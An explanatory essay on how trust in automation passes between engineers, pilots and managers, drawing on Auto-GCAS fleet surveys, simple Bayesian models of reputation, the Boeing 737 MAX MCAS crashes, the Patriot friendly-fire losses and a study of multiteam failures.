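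The person with totals of 6 and 4 has a trust of 0.60 in the machine. If *g* is 10, a colleague reports a trust of 0.9, and the person's trust in that colleague is 0.8, his *α* rises by 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 and his trust in the machine rises to about 0.68. If his trust in the colleague is only 0.2, *α* rises by 0.6 and his trust in the machine rises to only about 0.62.

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched images for threats with two simulated drones. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, at ten locations. Participants then rated that drone, told their partner the rating, and rated the drone their partner had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of these ratings were typically off by 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A model that ignored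 the partner's reports was typically off by 0.085 and 0.107.

People did seem to use what their partners told them, but the improvement in fit is less impressive than it looks. Guo and colleagues judged each model on the same ratings they had fitted it to, and their model had six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, compared with four for the simpler one. Extra numbers almost always improve this kind of fit. They also didn't compare their model with one that counts every colleague's report equally. The experiment therefore supports the idea that reports matter, but not the more specific claim that they matter in proportion to trust in the colleague.

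The model also assumes that people report their trust honestly. Participants had little reason to misreport it, since their bonus depended on the pair's performance. A manager who might lose funding, or an engineer who expects blame, has more reason to sound confident.

Even honest reports can spread mistakes. A colleague might keep reporting a trust of 0.9 in a machine that is right only 60% of the time. Under this rule, a listener with no experience of the machine gradually moves towards 0.9, even if the colleague has learned nothing since the first report. A report that matches what the listener already believes changes nothing, although independent agreement should make him more confident.

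People on the same project can keep different levels of trust. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied three engineers and two pilots who had tested an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The aircraft taxied more gently than a human pilot would. The engineers saw this as correct behaviour, but a pilot sometimes lost patience and took over. Pilots also accepted more violent test manoeuvres when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. The study's trust ratings are weak evidence of how trust changed, because the five participants gave them only afterwards, while reviewing recordings, and several of the researchers worked for the company that developed the system. However, the pilots' decisions to take over suggest that they had not adopted the engineers' standards by working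 alongside them.

### How long does a reputation last?

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how reputation and experience might combine. A person starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose one pilot thinks so highly of the engineers that he starts as if he had already seen their system succeed 18 times and fail twice. Another starts neutral, as if he had seen one success and one failure. Both then watch the system succeed in 70% of its trials, and each estimates its success rate by adding the new results to his starting counts.

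| What both pilots have seen | Estimate with a good reputation | Estimate with a neutral start | Weight of the good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 7 successes in 10 trials | 0.83 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 70 successes in 100 trials | 0.73 | 0.70 | 17% |

After ten trials, for example, the first pilot has 25 successes out of 30, or 0.83, and the second has 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Reputation still accounts for 20 of the first pilot's 30 cases, or two-thirds of the weight. After 100 trials it accounts for only 20 of 120, and the two pilots' figures nearly agree.

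A system's reputation loses influence as a pilot's own trials add up, however long that takes. A pilot who uses an autopilot on every flight will have seen 20 trials within weeks, and his own experience will then count as much as the reputation. If a collision-avoidance system acts only once every two years for each pilot, reaching 20 trials would take him 40 years. A reputation therefore lasts longest for systems that rarely act, such as Auto-GCAS. *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, an article from Air University, reports that Auto-GCAS doesn't interfere very often. *Distrust of Automation* (2021) gives a total of four confirmed saves, from slides dated May 2017. The system had then been in the fleet for more than two years, and most pilots had no save of their own to learn from.

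Pilots could still learn from each other. If 400 pilots each saw one activation every two years and all shared their reports, they would hear of 20 activations in about five weeks. This works only if the reports describe separate events, because 20 pilots repeating the same story provide only one piece of evidence.

Uneventful flights also provide some evidence. A pilot who flies 200 times without an unwanted pull-up has good reason to think that nuisance activations are rare, but he has learned almost nothing about whether the system would save him. Even if he soon comes to trust from experience that it won't interfere, his trust that it will prevent a crash still depends on what he thinks of the engineers.

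Real pilots may weigh failures more heavily than successes. With equal weights, one failure at the start would lower the first pilot's estimate only from 0.90 to 0.86, but pilots may turn a system off after a single mistake, as one of them predicted. The model by Guo and colleagues can give failures this extra weight. If one failure counted as five, the estimate would fall to 0.72, so a good reputation that had lasted for years without a test might disappear after one bad flight.

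### Higher trust or more accurate trust?

In the example, the good reputation made the first pilot's estimate less accurate. If the system's true success rate is 0.70, his estimate is still 13 percentage points too high after ten trials, while the neutral pilot's is three points too low. But if the true rate were 0.90, his initial estimate, based on the reputation, would have been right. After nine successes in ten trials, his estimate would be 0.90 and the neutral pilot's 0.83. Relying on a reputation is reasonable to the extent that well-regarded teams build better systems.

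Carry-over can therefore improve calibration or damage it. If *T* is a pilot's trust, *C* is what the system deserves on the same scale, and carry-over raises trust by an amount *d*, the pilot ends up closer to the right level only if

*C* − *T* > *d*/2.

An increase in trust helps a pilot only if his trust started below *C* by more than half the increase. With *C* at 0.70, a rise of 0.15 helps a pilot who starts at 0.50, because it takes him to 0.65 and cuts his error from 0.20 to 0.05. The same rise harms a pilot who starts at 0.65, because it takes him to 0.80 and doubles his error from 0.05 to 0.10. The greater trust in the system that Hobbs and colleagues describe could therefore help or harm a pilot, depending on where his trust started.

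Trust based on the engineers' reputation applies to everything they make, so it can't help a pilot judge that he should trust the system over a desert but be more careful in a valley. Better design changes *C* instead of *T*, so a pilot who used to trust the system too much could become well calibrated without trusting it any less. Explanations can help him distinguish between situations, but only if engineers include the system's weaknesses and pilots act on what they hear.

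Information about the task can also improve trust calibration. In the Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, some participants saw background information about conditions such as dust storms, but nothing about who had built the AI. They made better judgements than participants who saw no background information, were better at recognising where the AI went wrong, and trusted it more in line with its reliability.

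## Did pilots outside the project come to trust the system?

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in September 2014. Probably few of the pilots who then flew with it had met the people who built it. If the test pilots had trusted the system mainly because they knew and respected the engineers, these pilots had little reason to trust it, but they should have come to trust it if the test pilots' trust came from how it behaved.

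Pilots outside the project had good reason to want the system to work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate ground collisions in the last two months of 2014. One had become disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico, and the other had lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East. Within four months of the first installations, the system had saved two other pilots.

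From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises the results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in the system | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
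| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced at least one automatic recovery. In the first-year survey it was about 12%, or 17 pilots.

Trust clearly rose, but the table can't show by how much, because Lyons describes trust in words and gives no scores. He also doesn't say whether the same pilots took part each year. Fewer took part each year, and if the doubters dropped out, trust would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

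### The first year

The first survey measured pilots' attitudes to the system and several psychological factors. Trust was related to how well pilots thought the system performed, the benefits they saw in it, and their "perfect automation schema", which is how far a person expects automation to be nearly flawless. Because the schema is a characteristic of the pilot, two pilots with identical experience of Auto-GCAS could still trust it differently. The survey can't establish causation, since pilots may have rated the system's benefits more highly because they already trusted it.

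Ho and colleagues interviewed pilots in the same year and found that they generally received the system well. This sounds more favourable than "moderate at best", but a pilot can welcome efforts to prevent these crashes and still doubt the version in his own aircraft. Pilots found the case for having such a system very strong. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has a web page titled *Auto GCAS* that cites Air Force statistics attributing 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

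However, pilots knew little about how the system worked, and Lyons reports a lot of confusion. Evidently, the rumours and mistaken identities that researchers had found around the test programme also existed outside it.

The same slides contain the most direct evidence that the project's reputation reached pilots outside it. Pilots thought highly of the test community's "pedigree", and Lyons writes that this helped, but he doesn't say how much or how many pilots mentioned it. Pedigree alone was not enough, because trust in the first year was moderate at best.

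### Early faults and the off switch

The system made many errors in its early days with the fleet, which left pilots uncertain about it. Some units flew with it off in the first year. One pilot had predicted that a mistake would lead pilots to do this, but Lyons doesn't say that the errors were the reason. Trust rose over the next two years despite the early errors.

According to Lyons, pilots' trust after an error depended on what they believed had caused it and whether they had technical information about it. For example, a pilot who learns that a failed sensor caused a needless pull-up can limit his distrust to flights on which that sensor is faulty. Engineers are often the only people who can explain this, so they can affect the trust of a pilot they have never met.

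Pilots also switched the system off for formation flights and, it seems, for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another aircraft to inspect it. A sudden pull-up could be dangerous with another aircraft a few metres away. Turning the system off only for those flights may have been sensible, and if so, it was a sign of good resolution. A unit that kept it off all the time gave up its protection on every flight. But practices varied between units, and a pilot who followed his unit's policy was not necessarily acting on his own opinion of the system.

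### One student's flight

Lyons says pilots' opinions reached a "tipping point" in the second year because of a video. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes how a student with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted at 8.4 g while practising hard manoeuvres. His F-16 went into a steep, uncontrolled descent, and Auto-GCAS recovered it. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The video, filmed through the head-up display, became public in September 2016.

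By the third year nearly everyone knew about the saves, and the video had become "kind of legendary". It probably helped that the pilot was unconscious, so sceptics couldn't argue, as they can about most recoveries, that the pilot would have pulled up in time. The incident was also hard to dismiss as a problem for bad pilots, because good pilots can faint too.

The video shows that the system can work but not how often it fails. Even ten filmed recoveries would not tell pilots the failure rate, because people choose what to film. The researchers later recommended showing pilots videos of both good and bad performance, and warned that seeing only successes could lead people with little experience of a system to trust it too much.

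### What pilots learned for themselves

By the third year, all the pilots trusted the system, although only about a third had experienced an automatic activation.

Even the pilots who had experienced an activation had not usually been saved by it. In the third-year survey, 34% of 77 pilots, or about 26, reported one, but the system had only four confirmed saves across the whole fleet by May 2017, and had saved only 12 aircraft years later. Most of these activations must have been something else, such as nuisance activations or recoveries that began when the pilot was about to pull up anyway. They showed pilots what an activation was like, and perhaps how often the system interfered, but gave them much less evidence of whether it would save them.

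From the second year, pilots' training also had to include practice with the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), which lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery. This made the manoeuvre familiar, and Lyons reports that using PARS on real missions also increased trust in Auto-GCAS. But a pilot who activates PARS has already noticed the danger. He learns that the aircraft can fly the recovery, but he still has to trust that Auto-GCAS will notice a danger he has missed.

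An activation might also embarrass a pilot, since it suggests that he was about to hit the ground. Ho's interviewers asked about stories and reputation, and Lyons records both good and bad stories about the system, but he does not say whether activations damaged pilots' standing. If pilots feared embarrassment, some may not have reported their activations, in which case the true rates would be higher than those in the table.

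### Were the test pilots and engineers right?

The test pilots had cared most about false alarms, then about reliability. The operational pilots broadly agreed, and by the second year their trust depended mainly on the system's performance. The test pilots therefore seem to have understood what other pilots would want from the system.

The engineers did not foresee everything that would annoy pilots outside the project, although they had argued that their nuisance budget should suit any aircraft. In the second year, pilots became increasingly concerned about what Lyons calls a "novel nuisance factor", which he doesn't describe. It may have come from a kind of flying that the tests had covered poorly. By the third year a fix was on the way. In the meantime, pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it, and their trust stayed very high. Pilots can apparently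 tolerate a known fault better than the test pilots' dislike of nuisance activations would suggest.

Those who had supported the chevrons, the symbols that close together on the display as a recovery approaches, turned out to be mostly right. Operational pilots liked the chevrons very much from the first year because they made the system predictable. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving at a ground target and firing the aircraft's gun).

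Lyons's results show that pilots found the chevrons useful, but he doesn't report how low pilots flew with and without the chevrons. The results therefore don't settle whether opponents were right to worry that pilots would use them to go lower.

Test pilots had also said that they would trust a new technology more if a fellow pilot presented it. The way stories of saves spread through the squadrons fits this. They predicted that older pilots would be slower to trust the system, but Lyons gives no results by age.

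### The record since then

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the latest total, which comes from the manufacturer. On December 2, 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive credited Auto-GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, one of which was evidently carrying two people. Hobbs and Li, at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), had given the same figures in late 2023, so either the system made no further saves in three years or the company was repeating an old number. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated and probably earlier page, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

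These totals include only successes. To measure how reliable the system is in real emergencies, we would also need to know how many times it should have saved an aircraft and didn't. Even if it had never failed, 12 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. The fleet's record is therefore much too short to confirm the designers' estimate that the system could prevent 98% of such crashes, although it does show that the system has saved lives.

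Engineers kept working on the system after it entered service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, written when Auto-GCAS had been credited with saving four pilots, reports that the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* described the F-16 version as still being expanded and upgraded.

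Other fleets have adopted the system too. The F-35 received it in 2019. Around September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. These decisions are good evidence that the managers who buy aircraft have come to value the system, but they don't show what the pilots think.

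A fleet can also lack the system for reasons other than its managers' distrust. Taiwan upgraded 139 older F-16s without Auto-GCAS because their analogue flight controls made it complicated to install. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that one of these aircraft was lost on a night mission on January 6, 2026. Its pilot had said that a computer fault prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, and then that he was ejecting. It is unclear whether Auto-GCAS would have saved him. Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up installation of the system, which reports suggested would not reach all the older aircraft until 2028.

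### Would they trust the next system?

If pilots trusted Auto-GCAS because they trusted the institutions behind it, they should also have some trust in the next system from those institutions. The researchers came close to testing this when they gave 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots written descriptions of two planned systems. One was an automatic air collision avoidance system, which would steer fighters away from each other. The other was an autonomous wingman, an aircraft that would fly itself but take orders from the pilot leading the flight. They asked the pilots what would be the biggest barrier to trusting each system.

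Pilots' worries about the collision-avoidance system were mostly about its performance. F-16 pilots mentioned its reliability, its data links with other aircraft and interference with their flying. F-22 pilots also mentioned interference, as well as the possibility that the system would put them at a disadvantage in combat. Some pilots feared that in close formation the system might avoid one aircraft by steering into another.

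Pilots had a wider range of worries about the wingman. Both F-16 and F-22 pilots thought it would add to their workload and disliked having no human to make its decisions. F-16 pilots also doubted its reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that it could adapt to the unexpected. Other concerns included hacking, who would be accountable for its actions, and the chance that it would fly into their aircraft. Some of these worries may reflect the fact that the wingman was still mainly a concept, while the air collision system had already flown in tests. The wingman would also have far more decisions to make than a system with one job.

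Several pilots spoke well of Auto-GCAS in these interviews but still had doubts about the related air collision system. Their doubts are only limited evidence that trust in one system does not carry over to the other, because the interviewers asked only about barriers to trust, and even a very trusting pilot would try to name one. The researchers also noticed that pilots' trust in the air collision system rose almost at once when an expert showed them a video of it working in a close, high-speed pass. They did not measure the change, but it resembles the effect of the student's video on trust in Auto-GCAS.

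### Who or what earned the trust?

The test community's good reputation appears only in the first-year results, while performance and stories of saves dominate the later ones. This is consistent with trust starting from reputation and later depending on evidence, although Lyons may just have left reputation off the later slides. Based on these results, performance and other pilots' accounts of it probably explain most of the rise in trust, with training making the system easier to understand.

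Relations inside the project could still have mattered a great deal by shaping the design, since the nuisance budget came from the engineers' work with test pilots. In the survey, an ordinary F-16 pilot's trust would appear as a response to performance, even if that performance depended on engineers and pilots having understood each other years before.

The operational pilots were not completely cut off from the engineers either. The study helped to change the trust it was measuring, because the researchers passed on pilots' comments, which engineers used to improve the system. The researchers also gave activation data to stakeholders in the programme, who had known very little about how the system behaved outside testing.

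Saves, fixes and training all arrived over the same few years, and the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to pilots' trust. The staggered rollout offered a chance to separate some of these effects. Newer F-16s had Auto-GCAS from 2014, while Lockheed Martin expected the older Block 30 aircraft to get it only in 2020. Block 30 pilots could hear the same stories and watch the same video, but had no experience of the system in their own aircraft. If researchers had surveyed both groups in 2017, comparing the answers would have given a rough idea of how much flying with the system added to trust, beyond what pilots heard from others.

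## What happens when the groups disagree, or agree on something false?

After Auto-GCAS entered service, its engineers learned about problems from pilots and fixed them using what the pilots told them. Without that contact, engineers and operators tend to develop different mental models of a system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-run systems, explained that designers think of the system they meant to build, while operators learn from the one they use, so their models can differ more as the system changes and people find new ways to use it.

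Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's argument to AI. Operators often depart from the designers' procedures for good reasons. They may be short of time or know a safer method from experience the designers lack. After an accident, though, investigators can call any departure an error, and others may use that as an argument for automating the operator's job. Dobbe adds that other people who depend on an automated system also form mental models of it, so he recommends comparing and updating everyone's models periodically.

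His example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that her distraction was the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

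Dobbe treats this as a failure to align mental models, but the driver presumably knew she was meant to watch the road. Uber made the worse mistake by misjudging its drivers, since people find it hard to keep watching a car that nearly always drives itself. Dobbe doubts that stricter procedures would solve such problems. He prefers Leveson's design principles, which include giving operators more than one way to reach safety, and enough time and feedback to notice and undo a mistake.

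### What Boeing's engineers assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much better documented case. Two of these airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. A function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a critical part in both crashes.

The aircraft's new, larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to counter this. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor showed too high an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five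 seconds later.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The company's engineers assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

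Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator that reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews who died therefore had to work out which of several alarms mattered most, whereas the pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve.

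Boeing also had evidence that its pilots could be slow to respond. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in November 2012 in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, assumes a response within four seconds. On the Indonesian flight, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds. If the stabiliser moved at a steady speed, a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have stopped it after 40% of that movement, and a pilot who took ten seconds would have reacted only as it finished.

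Some people at Boeing did see the danger. In 2015 an employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Boeing's test pilots were among those who discounted the concerns about faulty sensor readings. Unlike the Auto-GCAS test pilots, who had been fairly good guides to what other pilots wanted, they were poor judges of what airline crews could cope with. Having pilots on a project evidently doesn't guarantee that engineers will learn how other pilots will react.

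### What the managers wanted and what pilots heard

Boeing's managers wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

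This gave people at Boeing a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead. Boeing was also under schedule pressure because it was competing with a new Airbus.

In March 2016 Teal and the programme's general manager approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Teal said he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Accounts of what Boeing checked afterwards differ slightly. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the new version in a simulator and Boeing left its hazard rating unchanged.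 The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse how it might fail.

Within hours of approving the change that made MCAS more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but the removal left airline pilots unaware that MCAS existed. The computer-based course for pilots moving to the MAX took about two hours by the FAA's estimate. Boeing had also known since August 2017 that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, but a manual it supplied to Lion Air a year later still described the alert as working.

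### What the groups could have told each other

The day before the Indonesian crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew used two switches to cut the electric power that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches. The next day's crew faced more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes and eventually lost control.

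| Group | What some of its members knew | What it could have learned from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had reacted slowly | How airline crews cope with several alarms at once |
| Managers | What simulator training would cost Boeing | The weaknesses the engineers had found, and what pilots would need to know |
| Airline pilots | What a cockpit is like with several alarms sounding and, after the earlier flight, that the cut-off switches worked | That MCAS existed, and what could set it off |

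Telling pilots more might not have prevented both crashes. In November 2018 the FAA warned pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and told them to use the cut-off switches if this happened. Three days later Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines. The following March, data from the Ethiopian aircraft were consistent with its crew using the switches, but MCAS had already moved the stabiliser so far that they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Shortly before impact the electric power was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Engineers who understood how crews react under pressure could have done more good by changing the design, for instance so that one bad sensor could not trigger MCAS.

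The crashes also came partly from assumptions about pilots that Boeing's engineers and the FAA shared. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for all its models. Airline pilots could have challenged the assumptions if anyone had shown them the complete failure. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, described a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval and what its crews experienced. He stressed that the NTSB's recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions, so we can't tell from them how much better another crew might have done.

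The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had access to an estimated 600,000 pages of records, but only Democratic staff wrote its report, and the language is often accusatory. The report's facts about the simulator tests, the contract and the manual are more useful here than its judgements about motive.

In June 2019 Dan Carey, who led the union of American Airlines pilots, told Congress that it was presumptuous to claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that the system for designing and certifying aircraft "has failed us". Both criticised the people behind the aircraft as much as its software. This resembles the carry-over of trust from people to machines, but in reverse, because the machine's failure had damaged trust in its makers and regulators. Testimony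 from two prominent witnesses can't show how far ordinary pilots' trust fell or how much of it later returned.

### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two British airmen and one American pilot (Scientific American, *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*). The main problem was a confidence in the system's automatic mode that nearly everyone shared. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes crews, commanders and developers who had all come to trust that mode too much. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

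In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a target is easier to misidentify. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

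That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each shot. After the war, the Army was very confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced crews' training and the level of experience it expected of them.

Experience can mislead people in this way even if they interpret every event correctly. Suppose that 20,000 friendly flights pass within range of a system, and it mistakes one in 10,000 of them, or two aircraft, for missiles. Its crews would see it identify friendly aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time. But if only nine enemy missiles arrive in the same period, and the system fires at all of them and at the two misidentified aircraft, two of its 11 shots will be at friendly aircraft. These flight numbers and error rates are invented,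 but the real total in 2003 was also two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. A system can have a low error rate overall and a much higher one among its shots, just as the ground-collision alarm can be 99% accurate even though most of its warnings are false.

Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* describes how a Patriot crew shot at a British Tornado jet on March 22, 2003, assuming it was an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had accepted the system's identification, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

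As a safeguard, commanders then kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before a shot. About a week and a half later, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. This loss therefore also involved a misunderstanding among the operators, and it was possible only because, under the safeguard, an order to make the launchers ready also allowed them to fire.

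An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised the Army's training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. In 2004 the head of the air-defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane was worried about crews' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted trust in automation". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* identifies users, technical design and organisations as sources of excessive deference to machines, and the Patriot losses involved all three.

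At least one person, Hawley, did not share the general confidence. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence and urging system and training developers to be careful with the automatic mode. They did not act on his advice. After the losses, a senior technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This is Hawley's own account, and it favours him. He also admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error people will make than when or how often. But he wrote the warning 11 years before the losses, so hindsight can't explain it.

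He also blames the way the Pentagon develops systems. Officials fix the requirements early and leave most realistic testing until the design is nearly finished, so what operators learn comes too late to change much. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a similar argument using Patriot and three other military cases. The armed forces often contract out their software and limit input from the people who will use it, so Ding looks for the causes of accidents in design decisions made decades earlier. Ding also cites the Navy's review of a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering trained operators.

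After the losses, the Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught crews to question how the system identifies a target. Hawley notes in *Controlling Armed Robots* that the Army also slowly began to move away from the fully automatic mode. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

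### Forty failures between teams

Individual accidents may be unusual, so it helps to look for patterns across many. Campbell, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Multiteam Systems Across Context and Type*, studied 40 failures in multiteam systems, which are groups of teams that have their own aims but depend on each other to reach a common goal. The cases included air crashes, ship collisions, firefighters' deaths, responses to shootings, and the late launch of the US government's health insurance website.

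Four researchers built a timeline of each case, mostly from official investigations. They then labelled what people did using a list of 29 behaviours, such as tracking another team's progress or sending it a new plan, and recorded whether each one happened within a team or between teams. They practised on ten cases and coded the other 30 in rotating pairs, who agreed 87% of the time on average. In total, they labelled 3,203 behaviours.

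About two-thirds of these took place within teams. Campbell and colleagues report 66%, but their published counts give 63%. The share rose slightly as the crises went on, which suggests that teams under stress turned inward. In one case, an engine on a Nigerian airliner stopped responding to the throttle. The captain decided that an engineer could not help, and the crew contacted no other team for nearly half an hour. They declared an emergency about two minutes before the crash, which killed all 153 people on board.

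Teams could evidently keep each other informed without working out together what the information meant. The published counts include 336 cases of teams telling each other about progress, resources, changing conditions or problems, compared with 198 within teams. But only 50 of the 3,203 behaviours, or 1.6%, were exchanges in which teams tried to reach a shared understanding of what had gone wrong.

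Whether this imbalance caused the failures is much less clear. Members of one crew naturally do more with each other than with outsiders, and successful teams may show the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues tried to check this by coding a standard procedure for landing an aircraft, in which 69% of behaviours were between the flight crew and air traffic control, compared with 16% in the most similar failures. But a written procedure leaves out much of what people do and say in a cockpit, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

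The study also offers little evidence about engineers and managers. It covers only the time people spent carrying out the task, which in the physical cases was between two minutes and about ten hours. It would therefore have missed the decisions that shaped MCAS and Patriot. Five cases were long projects or other mainly intellectual work, including the insurance website and an automated baggage system at Denver's airport, and these are closer to the relations among operators, engineers and managers. In this small group, slightly more of the behaviour was between teams than within them. The website launched late even though 66% of the behaviour was between teams, so more contact between teams is not enough to make a project succeed.

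### How often does misunderstanding do harm?

Researchers chose all these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can show how misunderstanding leads to harm, but not how often it does. The invented figures below illustrate why. Each column describes 1,000 projects, five of which end in an accident.

| | If misunderstanding makes no difference | If misunderstanding is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
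| Projects with a serious misunderstanding | 800 | 200 |
| Accidents among them | 4 (0.5%) | 4 (2%) |
| Projects without one | 200 | 800 |
| Accidents among them | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.125%) |

Whichever column is true, a researcher who studied only the accidents would find a serious misunderstanding in four out of five. Misunderstanding has no effect on the chance of an accident in the left-hand column, but makes one 16 times as likely in the right-hand column. Even then, 98% of the projects with a serious misunderstanding have no accident. To tell which column is true, researchers need to know how common misunderstanding is in projects that went well.

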